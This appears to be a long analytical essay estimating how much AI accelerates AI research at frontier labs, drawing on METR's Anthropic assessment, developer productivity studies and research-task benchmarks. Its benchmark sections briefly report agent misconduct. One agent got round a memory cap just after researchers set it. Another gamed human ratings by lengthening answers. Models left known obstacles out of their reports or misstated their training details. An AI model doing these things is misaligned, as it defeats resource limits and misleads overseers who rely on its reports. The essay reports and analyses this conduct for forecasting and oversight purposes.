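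Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage combines the previous stage's output with human effort, such as reviewing and integrating the code. They fitted it to data on autocomplete, which helps only with writing lines of code, and got an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. With their fitted values, an unlimited supply of code would raise output at the next stage by only about 59%. The economist Charles Jones describes a similar ceiling for whole economies, which has the same form as Amdahl's law at unlimited speed.

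Newer tools have exceeded that limit, however. When Demirer and colleagues used the autocomplete fit to predict the effect of agents working alongside developers, it predicted only about a third of the actual rise in files, commits and pull requests. They attribute the gap to agents also helping directly with the later stages, so that the bottleneck moves to a later stage as AI improves. This supports Amdahl's law for any given tool but is a reason not to treat the human share as fixed. People who expect a short centaur phase have been making roughly the same argument.

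Some of the measured gain may reflect developers adopting tools when they were about to be busy. To check this, the researchers ran the same analysis on two tools without AI. A paid GitHub subscription showed no lasting effect on commits, and Docker, which packages software, showed a lasting effect of 23%, compared with 109% for the agents that work alongside developers. The figure for releases is harder to interpret because a release can contain more than it used to, so the count may understate the gain, and because the study covers only public projects. The number of new iPhone apps published each month rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 to about 100,000 by April 2026, but total use of new apps in the three months after release stayed flat, either because the extra apps weren't much good or because users had no attention to spare for them.

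The better evidence on how much work checking takes comes from a single company. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses the records of a mid-sized software firm whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their merged pull requests within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI with that of colleagues whose AI use did not change in the same months. Because developers adopted AI at different times, this comparison separates its effect from anything that affected the whole firm at once.

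Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3 a month, a factor of 2.09. Part of that rise was a general trend at the firm, and the researchers' preferred estimate of the gain within each developer is a factor of 1.46. Output jumped by about 12% when a developer started using AI and then grew with continued use, so a study of only a few weeks would have measured little more than the initial jump.

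Pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold. If every change had still needed a human review and reviewers had kept their old workload, volume could have grown only about 1.5-fold. Instead, each reviewer handled twice as many changes, and the firm turned to AI reviewers. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Changes labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging than comparable changes by the same author.

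He and colleagues found no rise in the share of changes that developers later had to undo, so the lighter checking did no obvious harm in the short run. Their measures would miss slower damage, such as code that becomes hard to maintain. They also treat the productivity gain as an upper bound on what is typical, because the firm was keen on AI and put no limit on spending. The size of the gain is also uncertain, because they did not assign AI use at random, and alternative methods put the average effect of adoption anywhere from 14% to 42%.

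The firm's response matters for forecasting because it makes r, the human time spent on checking, partly a choice. A lab that falls behind on review can hire reviewers, accept a slower pace, or raise uplift immediately by letting AI check AI's work.

There are signs of the same drift in AI research code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers open-source projects from 224 organisations that develop AI. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI. For pull requests with traces of AI, the rate was typically 8 percentage points lower. That gap disappears when the analysis weights the data by contributor, so a few prolific people may account for it. Among the heaviest automators, whom the paper calls fleet operators, the rate was already only about 50% before coding agents came into use, and it then fell below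 30%.

A lab can reduce human review without becoming autonomous. If people stop checking because they can't keep up, but AI still makes mistakes that only they would catch, the research still needs their review even though it no longer gets it. An outsider who judged autonomy by how much work people were doing would conclude too early that the lab was autonomous.

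## Estimating how much AI speeds up AI research today

The formulas for uplift require figures from a real lab, and until late 2026 the labs supplied almost all of those figures themselves. Then Anthropic let METR examine its internal data. The main conclusion of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, is that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they did before October 2025, mostly because of AI. This is the best evidence so far on the pace of progress at a frontier company, but it covers only one company, and outsiders cannot check most of it.

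### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's list of what they saw, which includes benchmark scores for unreleased models, past figures for algorithmic efficiency and training computation, Anthropic's surveys of its own staff, its spending on AI agents, and records of which employees had contributed to which advances. METR also interviewed about 15 of the company's key staff. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld data it considered too sensitive.

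METR then gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose whether they depended on the removed evidence. It concedes that the public has to rely on METR's judgement far more than would be ideal. Even full publication might not have settled the question, because much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to fit it together.

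There are some reasons to trust that judgement. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it access to models and free usage. Its staff also initially thought a marked acceleration would be surprising, because research gets harder as the easy gains run out and progress depends on growing computing power. Most of those who worked on the assessment now accept that the pace has roughly doubled, though the team still disagrees internally.

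### The trend before and after October 2025

METR's central estimate comes from the AECI, Anthropic's capabilities index. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before October 2025 with how fast they have risen since. Thomas, in *Claude aide Anthropic à développer ses prochains modèles*, gives an invented example in which the index used to rise by 15 points a year and now rises by 30, so the pace has doubled. METR estimates that the actual pace is now 1.9 times what it was, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic therefore seems to have made about as much progress on benchmarks in one year as in the two years before it.

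A year of releases is little data for a trend, so each model affects it a lot. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three of the models are unreleased and finished training between July and October. Anthropic's system card (the technical document published with a model) for Claude Haiku 5.5 had given an acceleration of 1.7x. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR got a higher figure because it included new models that Anthropic had not released.

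These models are also evidence about whether the trend became steeper or jumped once. Zvi grants that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview, with no other change in the rate. The difference matters to a forecaster because a single jump doesn't raise growth in later years. If the index normally rises 15 points a year and one model adds a further 13.5, that year also shows a gain of 28.5 points, but the next year's gain is 15 again. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the Mythos jump, suggested that growth might slow again in this way because Mythos Preview seemed to belong to a new tier of larger models. The jump could have come from extra computing power and faded once computing power returned to its trend.

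METR had data that outsiders lacked, and it is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration. Scores from the unreleased models make a one-off jump a weaker explanation, but it is still possible, since a run of three models over a few months could be luck.

METR's own range is wider than the confidence interval. METR thinks the current pace is around twice that of March 2024 to October 2025, but would not be surprised if it were closer to 1.3x or 3x. Thomas notes that the estimate varies by more than the interval when METR uses different methods. The wider range also has to account for the fact that the index may be a poor measure of capability.

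The AECI covers tasks with answers that are easy to check. Todd guesses in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that it contains more coding and agentic tasks than Epoch AI's index does. AI companies can train models most directly on such tasks, so scores may rise faster than the models' usefulness. An earlier METR study, summarised in METR's *Notes*, found that software maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the automated tests in SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark.

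The baseline may also be too low, since METR lists reasons to think that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow. On Thomas's invented scale, if the normal rate was 20 points a year rather than 15, then 28.5 points a year is only 1.4 times as fast. METR could also be underestimating the acceleration. It saw signs that some growth rates had risen further in recent months, and at times the AECI had grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects.

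### How much of the acceleration AI caused

METR attributes most of the current acceleration to AI. Infobae reports that METR puts the share at about 80%, with a lot of uncertainty. The figure is a judgement, because METR could not observe Anthropic without AI. In support of its view, METR ruled out faster growth in training computation, and interviews and staff surveys were consistent with AI doubling the pace. METR says other causes probably played a large role in late 2025, and that AI's share has grown since then.

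A change in training methods could be one such cause. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several kinds of curve to four measures of AI capability and compared how well each curve predicted data it had not been fitted to. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributes to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. So capability can accelerate for reasons that have little to do with how much AI helps researchers. The first reasoning models came out before October 2025, so they can't fully explain what happened afterwards, but Anthropic may have found something else since. Outsiders can't reproduce the 80% figure because of the redactions.

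The 1.9x is therefore not itself a progress multiplier. Let R be the new pace divided by the old one, and a the share of the increase that AI caused. Without AI, the pace would still have risen, to 1 + (1 − a)(R − 1). So

progress multiplier = R / (1 + (1 − a)(R − 1))

With R at 1.9 and a at 0.8, the pace without AI would have been 1.18 times the old pace, so the progress multiplier is 1.9/1.18, or about 1.6.

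| Current pace compared with the old one | AI caused 50% of the increase | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3x | 1.1x | 1.2x | 1.3x |
| 1.9x | 1.3x | 1.6x | 1.9x |
| 3x | 1.5x | 2.1x | 3x |

The calculation assumes that AI gave no help before October 2025. If AI was already making progress 10% faster by then, the middle figure rises from 1.6x to about 1.7x. The calculation also assumes that Anthropic would have kept up its old pace without AI. If it would instead have slowed down because research had become harder, the multiplier is even higher.

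### What Anthropic has said about its own pace

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report still put the speed-up from AI below twofold. Benzinga (2026) reported that the company had become less sure of this estimate because its task-based evaluations had begun to saturate.

According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, a private version of the same report gave Anthropic's central estimate as just below 2, which the company thought was more likely to be too high than too low. Anthropic also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR, which had access to the private version, calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97x. In its review of the August report, METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". This criticism is fair, because a reader of the public version could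 easily have imagined 1.3x.

In September, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5x, according to Zvi. This figure, METR's 1.9x and the Haiku card's 1.7x should not count as three independent estimates, because METR's and the Haiku card's differ mainly in which models they include.

Anthropic's statement in August and METR's in November can both be right. Anthropic compared its pace with what it would be without AI, while METR compared it with the past to get 1.9x. If other causes account for a fifth of the increase, AI's contribution falls short of a doubling even though the overall pace has nearly doubled. For the same reason, people can disagree about whether Anthropic has passed the threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom Zvi quotes, read the assessment alongside the policy and thought the company had already passed the threshold.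 Someone who requires a sustained doubling caused by AI alone could reasonably say that it has not, or at least that nobody has shown that it has.

Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the policy, replied to METR on the day of publication in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that "it's hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the research. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help other companies go faster. The causes were also commercially sensitive, and Anthropic was about to go public. McCandlish promised a report in the coming weeks with the company's own analysis of its pace and where it stands against the policy. That analysis would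 be most useful if it gave a central estimate and a range, which the public version of the August report did not.

### The gain came through people

Staff told METR that AI speeds up Anthropic's research mainly by assisting people, and less through fully autonomous work. METR saw some signs that autonomous work would soon matter more. According to McCandlish, AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

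Progress at Anthropic seems to have sped up noticeably while people were still directing the work, which is some of the strongest evidence so far on whether uplift or autonomy comes first. It makes autonomy less likely to arrive before a modest speed-up such as 1.5x, but it is weak evidence about how long the centaur phase will last. METR found no significant bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, but it is not confident in that finding, and its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed data.

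### Why randomised trials stopped working

An index shows how fast models improve, but not why. A randomised trial can identify causes, at least for individual tasks. METR ran the best-known one in early 2025, randomly assigning whether experienced open-source developers could use AI on each task in their own projects. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39% longer), although the developers thought AI was speeding them up.

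That result describes tools from early 2025, so it is out of date. It is still useful as a warning about self-reports, since skilled people were wrong even about the direction of the effect.

METR ran another trial with later AI tools and published the results in February 2026. Developers who had taken part in the first trial took 18% less time with AI (a 1.22x speedup), and newly recruited developers took 4% less (1.04x). Both confidence intervals included a slowdown of up to 9%. In *METR's developer productivity research*, Bowley (2026) objected to posts that presented the 18% as METR's new finding, because METR considered the data too compromised to give a reliable answer.

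Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, so some refused to take part in a trial that might require it, and others kept certain tasks out. Withholding tasks had already begun in the first trial. In the LessWrong post *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant recalls holding back tasks that felt too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. He also left out large, open-ended projects because they were hard to describe neatly, although AI might have helped more with those.

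Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take four hours without AI (the numbers are invented). AI halves the time for five of them and makes no difference to the others. With AI, all ten take 30 hours instead of 40, so the true speed-up is 1.33x. If the developer withholds the five tasks where AI helps, the trial measures no speed-up, however carefully METR assigns the rest. A larger trial would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't remove the bias. Because of this bias, METR concluded that AI probably did speed up open-source developers in late 2025, and possibly by much more than the data showed.

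One substitute is to estimate how long work done with AI would have taken without it. METR (2026) had a language model do this for 5,305 records of its technical staff using the coding agent Claude Code. The model's estimates were on average within a factor of two to three of 34 estimates by staff. That is too rough to tell a twofold gain from a fivefold one on a single task, although errors may partly cancel over thousands of tasks. METR treats the results as an upper bound on the overall gain, since they cover only work done with an agent.

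### What technical workers and Anthropic's staff report

Surveys avoid the refusal problem because nobody has to give up AI to answer one. METR surveyed 349 technical workers about the AI tools available around March 2026 and asked in three ways how much AI had increased the value of their work. It also asked how much money they would want for giving up the tools, which forces people to weigh AI against something else they care about. The median reported gains in value ranged from 1.4x to 2x, but METR's *Featured Research* cautions that "there are reasons to be skeptical of the magnitude".

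Anthropic's staff report far larger gains, including about 4x from Claude Mythos Preview. In Slack polls in October 2026, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model put their productivity at an average of about 12 times what it would be without AI. According to The Indian Express, that was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, which implies about 6x for that model. METR considers the polls very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and because one person's gain is different from the whole company's.

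Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains what the 4x figure would mean if taken literally. Anthropic would be indifferent between keeping its AI and having every technical employee do four hours of work in each hour, including meetings and thinking, without AI. The essay's author thinks even this much help from AI is very unlikely.

### How 12x can become 2x

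The step from the polls to the pace of progress is easier to follow with one imaginary engineer who answers "12x".

She is probably thinking of the work she does with AI. If coding and similar tasks took half her time before AI, and the other half is no faster, by Amdahl's law her total output rises only 1.8-fold. The Cobb-Douglas formula gives 12^0.5, or about 3.5-fold.

She may also be counting work she would not have bothered to do without AI. If she now runs twelve analyses a day instead of one, her output is 12 times as large, but she would have picked the most useful analysis first, so the other eleven are worth less. Workers in METR's survey reported the same kind of gap between speed and value.

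Progress also rises more slowly than research labour. With Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55, a labour uplift of 1.8 to 3.5 makes progress about 1.4 to 2 times as fast. METR's estimates imply 1.6x, which is within that range.

The two figures also cover different periods. The October polls describe the latest internal model, while the 1.9x is an average over the year since October 2025, and staff had weaker models for most of that year. Research done with the newest model will mostly show up in later models, so if staff are getting more help than they were in the spring, the index doesn't yet reflect all of the effect.

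A poll's average can also be misleading. If nine people answer 3x and one answers 93x, the average is 12x, which is far from what any of them reported.

A reported 12x is therefore compatible with a pace that has roughly doubled, if it refers only to certain tasks. If it referred to all research labour, the same exponent would make progress 3.9 times as fast, which is above the top of METR's range. For a 12x labour uplift to produce a progress multiplier of 1.6, the exponent would have to be about 0.2. That would mean research labour hardly matters to progress, and few people who believe the polls seem to believe that.

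### Combining the sources into a range

A forecaster should start by choosing one quantity, one company and one date, such as the progress multiplier at Anthropic in October 2026, and convert every source's estimate to match. The conversions below use the exponent of 0.55 wherever a source gives an uplift to labour.

| Evidence | What it measured | Implied progress multiplier | Likely direction of error |
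|---|---|---|---|
| METR's AECI trend, 80% due to AI | 1.9x pace at Anthropic | 1.6x | Unclear |
| Merged code at Anthropic, as Kwa interprets it | About 2.5x labour uplift | 1.7x | Too high |
| Anthropic staff polls, applied to half the job | 12x on some tasks | 1.4x to 2x | Too high |
| METR's survey of technical workers | 1.4x to 2x value of work | 1.2x to 1.5x | Too low for Anthropic, too high as self-report |
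| METR's later trial, returning developers | 1.22x speed on tasks | 1.1x | Too low |

The AECI trend should get the most weight because it is the only one that measures progress directly. It still needs to be corrected for causes other than AI, and the range should come from plausible values of both the pace and the AI share. Combining METR's low and high figures for the pace with an AI share of 80% gives 1.2x to 2.1x. A forecaster who thinks the share is lower could go down to 1.1x, and one who thinks it is 100% could go up to 3x, but each of these requires both uncertain inputs to be off in the same direction.

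The other sources are a check on that range. The estimate from merged code agrees well with it but deserves only modest weight. Kwa warns that some of his colleagues at METR disagree with the estimate and that no one else has checked the mathematics. Anthropic's own *When AI builds itself* calls the company's eightfold rise in code "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". The trial and the survey concern other people with older or weaker tools. They make a very large multiplier before 2026 hard to believe, but they are poor evidence about Anthropic in October.

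Next, the forecaster should consider which sources are likely to share errors. The polls, interviews and code counts all come from Anthropic, and the people answering the polls may be the same people METR interviewed. Agreement among these sources therefore narrows the range less than agreement between separate companies would. News reports and commentary on METR's assessment add no independent evidence, however many repeat the 1.9x figure.

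According to Zvi, Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15x to 1.3x this year. A forecaster who found that reasonable should revise it substantially, because METR saw data that Greenblatt's forecast could not take into account, but shouldn't discard it because of one heavily redacted assessment.

With these weights, a reasonable estimate of Anthropic's progress multiplier in October 2026 is about 1.6, with a likely range of 1.2 to 2.2. The same exponent converts this to an uplift to all research labour of about 2.4, with a range of 1.4 to 4.2. The range should be wider for other frontier companies, particularly at the low end, because nobody has published a comparable assessment of any of them. The estimate should rise if Anthropic's unreleased models do as well on Epoch AI's independent index as on Anthropic's own, and fall if the next few models return to the old trend.

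## Establishing which research tasks still need people

METR's assessment implies that AI makes Anthropic's progress about 1.6 times as fast, but a forecaster can't tell from a company-wide figure which tasks still need a person. The date of autonomy depends on the hardest of those tasks. Epoch AI's taxonomy divides AI research into six phases, which OpenAI lists as deciding what to work on, designing ideas and specifications, building code and datasets, running experiments, analysing results, and communicating them. AI now does much of the building and running with occasional help, and on small problems the best model designs experiments at least as well as human experts. There is much less evidence about AI's ability to decide what to work on.

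### How much of the work AI leads

In September 2026 Anthropic introduced its R&D Automation Index, a prototype that estimates how much of the company's AI research and development Claude performs. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human in the loop). At AL3, AI does large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude led under 1% of the work in February and 26% in August. By August, more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or higher, but none was at AL5.

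A task that Claude leads still needs people. Someone wrote the prompt and supervised the work, so the 26% is not the share of research that would continue without staff. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* similarly notes that Anthropic is not claiming Claude can build its successor independently. The 26% is also the wrong value to use in the uplift formula for the share of work AI does, because prompting and supervising take human time.

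The rise may also overstate how much of the old work Claude has taken over. Suppose a lab has 100 tasks and AI leads one of them. AI then makes it easy to run 34 extra analyses that nobody would have run before, and it leads all of them. If every task counts equally, AI now leads 35 of 134 tasks, or 26%, without having taken over any more of the original 100. This example is extreme, but some of the work at Anthropic is probably new in this way. CNA's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that about 30,000 agents were working on the company's main internal platform at any one time in August. Anthropic drew its ratings from Slack messages and other internal records, and Business Today notes that the company acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work.

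OpenAI has published a more direct measure of how often people have to step in. It used an AI classifier to judge whether agents succeeded at tasks its researchers gave them, and grouped the tasks by how long they would have taken a person. Success rates generally rose in several of these groups between January and July 2026, but over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group involved at least one human intervention. For example, if agents had succeeded at 70 of 100 such tasks, they would have completed fewer than 35 without help.

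These figures could be wrong in either direction. OpenAI scored only the tasks whose outcome it could establish, which probably favours work that is easy to check. But researchers hand over harder tasks as agents improve, which holds down the success rate. Some interventions may also have saved time without being necessary. A forecaster would learn more from a fixed set of tasks that agents attempted twice, once with human help and once without.

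Noam Brown, a senior researcher at OpenAI, told The Information that he would choose GPT-5.6 over a human research intern for most tasks (*Nvidia’s New Hedge Against Chip Competitors?*). He was judging his own company's model, and interns usually work on questions that someone else has chosen.

### Building and running

AI works most independently on clearly specified tasks, such as rerunning somebody else's research. CORE-Bench tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results using the paper's code and data. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and saturated the benchmark fifteen months later, according to Anthropic.

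Newer models can also improve a training process. In November 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes the system card, in which OpenAI determined that Astra met its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement and Sol did not. Astra was the first model OpenAI had released that met it. *2027*, from the personal newsletter The Random Archivist, reports a test in which the models had to speed up the training of a small language model. Astra cut the training time by an average of about 43% and Sol by about 15%, which makes training roughly 1.75 and 1.17 times as fast. The test used short experiments on a single type of chip and could be scored by timing the training. It is good evidence about engineering ability, but a model could do very well on it without being able to choose a research question.

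*RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger experiment, which gave ten frontier models a whole post-training project. Post-training turns a model that can only continue text into an assistant that answers questions. Each agent started from the same Nvidia base model with 30 billion parameters and had six days and 1,000 GPU-hours on a shared cluster (one GPU-hour is one chip running for an hour). The researchers told the agents only to build the strongest model they could. The agents chose the training data, wrote the code and decided which version to submit.

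All ten agents produced working assistants. Nvidia had also post-trained the same base model, so Huang and colleagues measured how much of the gap between the base model and Nvidia's assistant each agent closed. The best agent, GPT-6 Astra, closed a median of 76% across 12 benchmarks, and the others closed between 32% and 57%. The agents then received people's votes on their models' answers and three more days to work. Astra's figure rose to 87%, but the median change among the ten agents was only 2 percentage points.

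In blind comparisons, people rated the Astra-trained assistant equal to Nvidia's after the researchers adjusted for length and formatting. Without that adjustment, Nvidia's assistant rated higher, and in a later round of direct comparisons it won 39 of 65 and lost 18. It also had its reasoning mode switched off throughout. The best agent therefore came close to a professional result on a well-understood job but did not equal it.

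The agents spent much of their time on memory errors, full disks and queues, as people might. They solved many of these problems themselves. GLM-5.3 gave up on a standard training program after seven hours and wrote its own, which ran about seven times faster.

The agents were worse at judging how well they were doing. Gemini 3.8 Flash stopped after 12 hours, with 981 of its GPU-hours unused, because its assistant had answered 59 of 60 questions correctly on a test Gemini had written. Astra submitted its final model at hour 43, then kept training for days without finding anything it preferred. Agents that used more computing power did not get better results on benchmarks or human ratings. A good supervisor could probably have helped Gemini by asking whether its test was hard enough.

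People also kept the cluster working. Agents once reserved so much memory that chips sat idle while other jobs waited, so the researchers capped memory at 64 GB per chip. One minute later, Grok 4.7 changed its evaluation jobs to request two chips instead of one, which let each job reserve more memory. Each agent had little reason to leave resources for the others' jobs, so someone had to settle the conflict.

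*RSI Arena* also falls well short of showing a model training its successor, because the agents post-trained a much smaller model and others had already done the expensive pre-training. Each agent ran only once, so the results are better evidence that agents can do this work than that they do it reliably.

### Why easily checked work goes first

Ryan Greenblatt estimates that AI's time horizon is about 20 times longer on easily verified software tasks than on METR's suite, but shorter on typical company tasks. If a model's horizon on METR's suite were 12 hours, its horizon on the easily verified tasks would be 240 hours, or six working weeks. A forecaster who used either figure as the horizon for research in general could be badly wrong.

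Training explains much of this difference. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a scorer grades each attempt, and training makes the model more likely to repeat the kinds of attempts that scored well. This works best when scoring is fast, cheap and reliable. If a set of software tests runs in a minute, one machine can score 1,440 attempts in a day. Finding out whether a research direction was worth pursuing might take six months of work and yield a single data point, which may be misleading because a sensible choice can fail through bad luck.

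A score also helps while the model is working. A coding agent can run the tests, read the error, change a line and try again until the tests pass. An agent choosing between two research programmes gets no such signal until somebody has spent a lot of time and computing power on one of them.

Labs can ask people to score work that a program can't, but a model may then learn to please the scorers. Something like this happened in the second stage of *RSI Arena*, where one agent concluded from the votes that answer length was "the only lever" and trained its assistant to write longer answers. Huang and colleagues also found that changes in human ratings were unrelated to changes on benchmarks. If experts scored research proposals, a model could learn to write proposals that experts like, whether or not the research would work.

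### Designing experiments and reading the results

P-Zero Research has now published its benchmark, which covers part of research taste. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gives models a fixed research problem and measures how well they design experiments and draw conclusions from them. The eight problems include selecting training data and training small language models.

The benchmark separates taste from coding by dividing the work between two agents. The model under test describes an experiment in words, and a second agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it and reports back. The model then chooses the next experiment. It can use one H100, a powerful Nvidia chip, for up to 40 hours, and each attempt can last up to five days. Twenty-four human researchers worked under the same limits with the same coding agent, and at least two attempted each problem. Jaffe and Sherburn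 compared the models with the best human attempt on each problem.

Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with a compute multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), meaning it needed less than half the computing power to reach the same result. GPT-4's multiplier had been only 0.03. An attempt by Claude Opus 5.5 cost about $282, compared with $9,123 for a human expert, a difference due mostly to the expert's salary.

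Frontier models' compute multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every 3.0 months since. Jaffe and Sherburn also calculated a performance multiplier, which compares the quality of the final results regardless of how quickly each model reached them. But this multiplier has doubled every 14.6 months since 2023, with no statistically significant change of pace.

The two measures can differ this much because the later hours of an experiment usually add less than the early ones. Take an expert whose score rises as follows (the figures are invented):

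| Hours of computing used | Expert's score |
|---|---|
| 1.25 | 0.2 |
| 2.5 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 0.8 |
| 20 | 0.9 |
| 40 | 1.0 |

A model that scores 0.9 after its 40 hours has a performance multiplier of 0.9. The expert reached 0.9 in 20 hours, half the model's time, so the model's compute multiplier is 0.5. If the next model scores 1.0, its performance multiplier is only 11% higher, but its compute multiplier is twice as high.

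The same curve may explain why only one of the measures accelerated. A weak model that improves from 0.2 to 0.4 doubles both multipliers, because the expert was gaining quickly at that stage. Near the expert's level, a small improvement in the result corresponds to many more hours of computing. Steady growth in quality would then look like a sudden acceleration in the compute multiplier as models approached human level, which is roughly the pattern Jaffe and Sherburn found. Models' judgement therefore might not have started improving faster in December 2025. But the benchmark has only eight problems and wide error bars, so it could also have missed a real acceleration in quality.

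The compute multiplier matters more if computing power for experiments limits progress, because a lab that needs half as much compute for each result can get twice as many results. A forecaster who wants to know whether a person could still improve the final result should look at the performance multiplier and the mistakes models make.

Some of those mistakes are basic. The strongest human experts first measured how much their results varied between runs, and later ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to see whether a gain was real. It also bundled several training runs into one experiment and seldom abandoned an idea partway through. A lab could fix much of this with better instructions, so these weaknesses may not last.

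Jaffe and Sherburn also asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments, given a description of each and the results of earlier ones. This skill matters for choosing which experiments to run, because a researcher who can predict a result doesn't need to spend computing power on running the experiment. Models have closed about half the gap between a crude guess and the best accuracy that random variation allows. If the trend continues, they will have closed 90% of it by October 2030, with a range from late 2029 to the end of 2031. This trend is much slower than a doubling every three months.

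### Choosing the question and working without a score

TasteVal's problems come with a clear goal and a fast way to measure success. Frontier researchers often have neither, so Jaffe and Sherburn made "messy" versions of four problems. They told the models that a hidden score existed but not how it worked, and the models had to devise their own way to measure progress.

On the messy versions of the problems, the models' compute multipliers roughly halved, from 1.12 to 0.54 for Claude Opus 5.0 and from 0.14 to 0.057 for the older Claude Opus 4.5. With only four problems, neither drop was statistically significant. The human experts never tried the messy versions and might have done worse on them too, so the models' performance relative to people may have fallen less than the multipliers did. The older model's multiplier fell by about the same proportion as the newer one's, so there is no sign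 yet that newer models cope better without a score.

Opus 5.0 often searched for public datasets that resembled what it guessed the hidden test would contain. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside part of its own training data, which was often a poor guide to its hidden score. Opus 5.0 seems to have shown better judgement, even though its multiplier fell by about as much as Opus 4.5's.

New ideas are another possible gap. A language model sorted 540 of the submissions by originality, from tuning a standard recipe to inventing a component that did not exist in the literature. None counted as an invention, and neither did any of about 1,600 experiments from the best attempts. The human experts didn't invent anything either, so this doesn't prove that people are still needed for originality. Of the experts' submissions, 20% tuned existing recipes, 72% combined published components and 8% modified one. Forty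 hours on one chip may be too little for anybody to invent much, or for an invention to show a benefit.

TASTE, Anthropic's own benchmark of taste in AI safety research, measures agreement with experts' preferences and gives less encouraging results. Zvi reports that once a shortcut is removed, newer models score worse than older ones, and some score below chance, meaning they disagree with the experts more often than random guessing would. TASTE doesn't test whether the research the experts preferred worked, so these models might have poor judgement or just a different view of what is worth doing.

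Neither benchmark tests whether AI can choose a research programme. The closest evidence comes from what labs ask AI to do. OpenAI sorted its agents' output by research phase and found that high-level planning still made up a minimal fraction of it in August 2026. This is only weak evidence that agents can't plan, because a decision takes far fewer words than the code that follows. But OpenAI says people still set its research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up a system.

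The most important contributions to model training at Anthropic still depend on people too, though Globaia notes that researchers there described "signs of life".

### Checking what AI reports

Even if AI did every other research task, someone would need to check whether its reports were true. In its system card for GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, as quoted by Zvi, OpenAI warns that both models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. In *RSI Arena*, Huang and colleagues compared the agents' descriptions of their finished models with the records and found some errors, including wrong training counts and hardware.

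These errors matter more in research than in ordinary software. If an agent doesn't mention that an experiment crashed halfway, the code may still run, but the lab might build its next model on a false conclusion.

Most of the checking is already automatic. Mint reports that Anthropic screens every action by its research and engineering agents before they carry it out. A second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review and sends about 50 of them to people. These systems look for dangerous behaviour, not incorrect scientific conclusions, but they show that a company can keep people responsible for oversight while those people read almost none of the material they oversee.

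OpenAI researchers also now get some of the help from AI that they used to get from each other. Attendance at several teams' office hours for troubleshooting experiments fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. A researcher who fixes a colleague's experiment sometimes notices that the experiment was a bad idea, so fewer such conversations could mean less informal review.

### Will the last skills lag?

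The argument for a long lag is that the tasks still left to people are largely the ones that are hard to score. Progress on benchmarks would then be a poor indicator of progress on these tasks, because almost every benchmark consists of tasks that can be scored. The slow trend in predicting experimental results fits this view, as does the drop on TasteVal's messy versions, if the drop is real.

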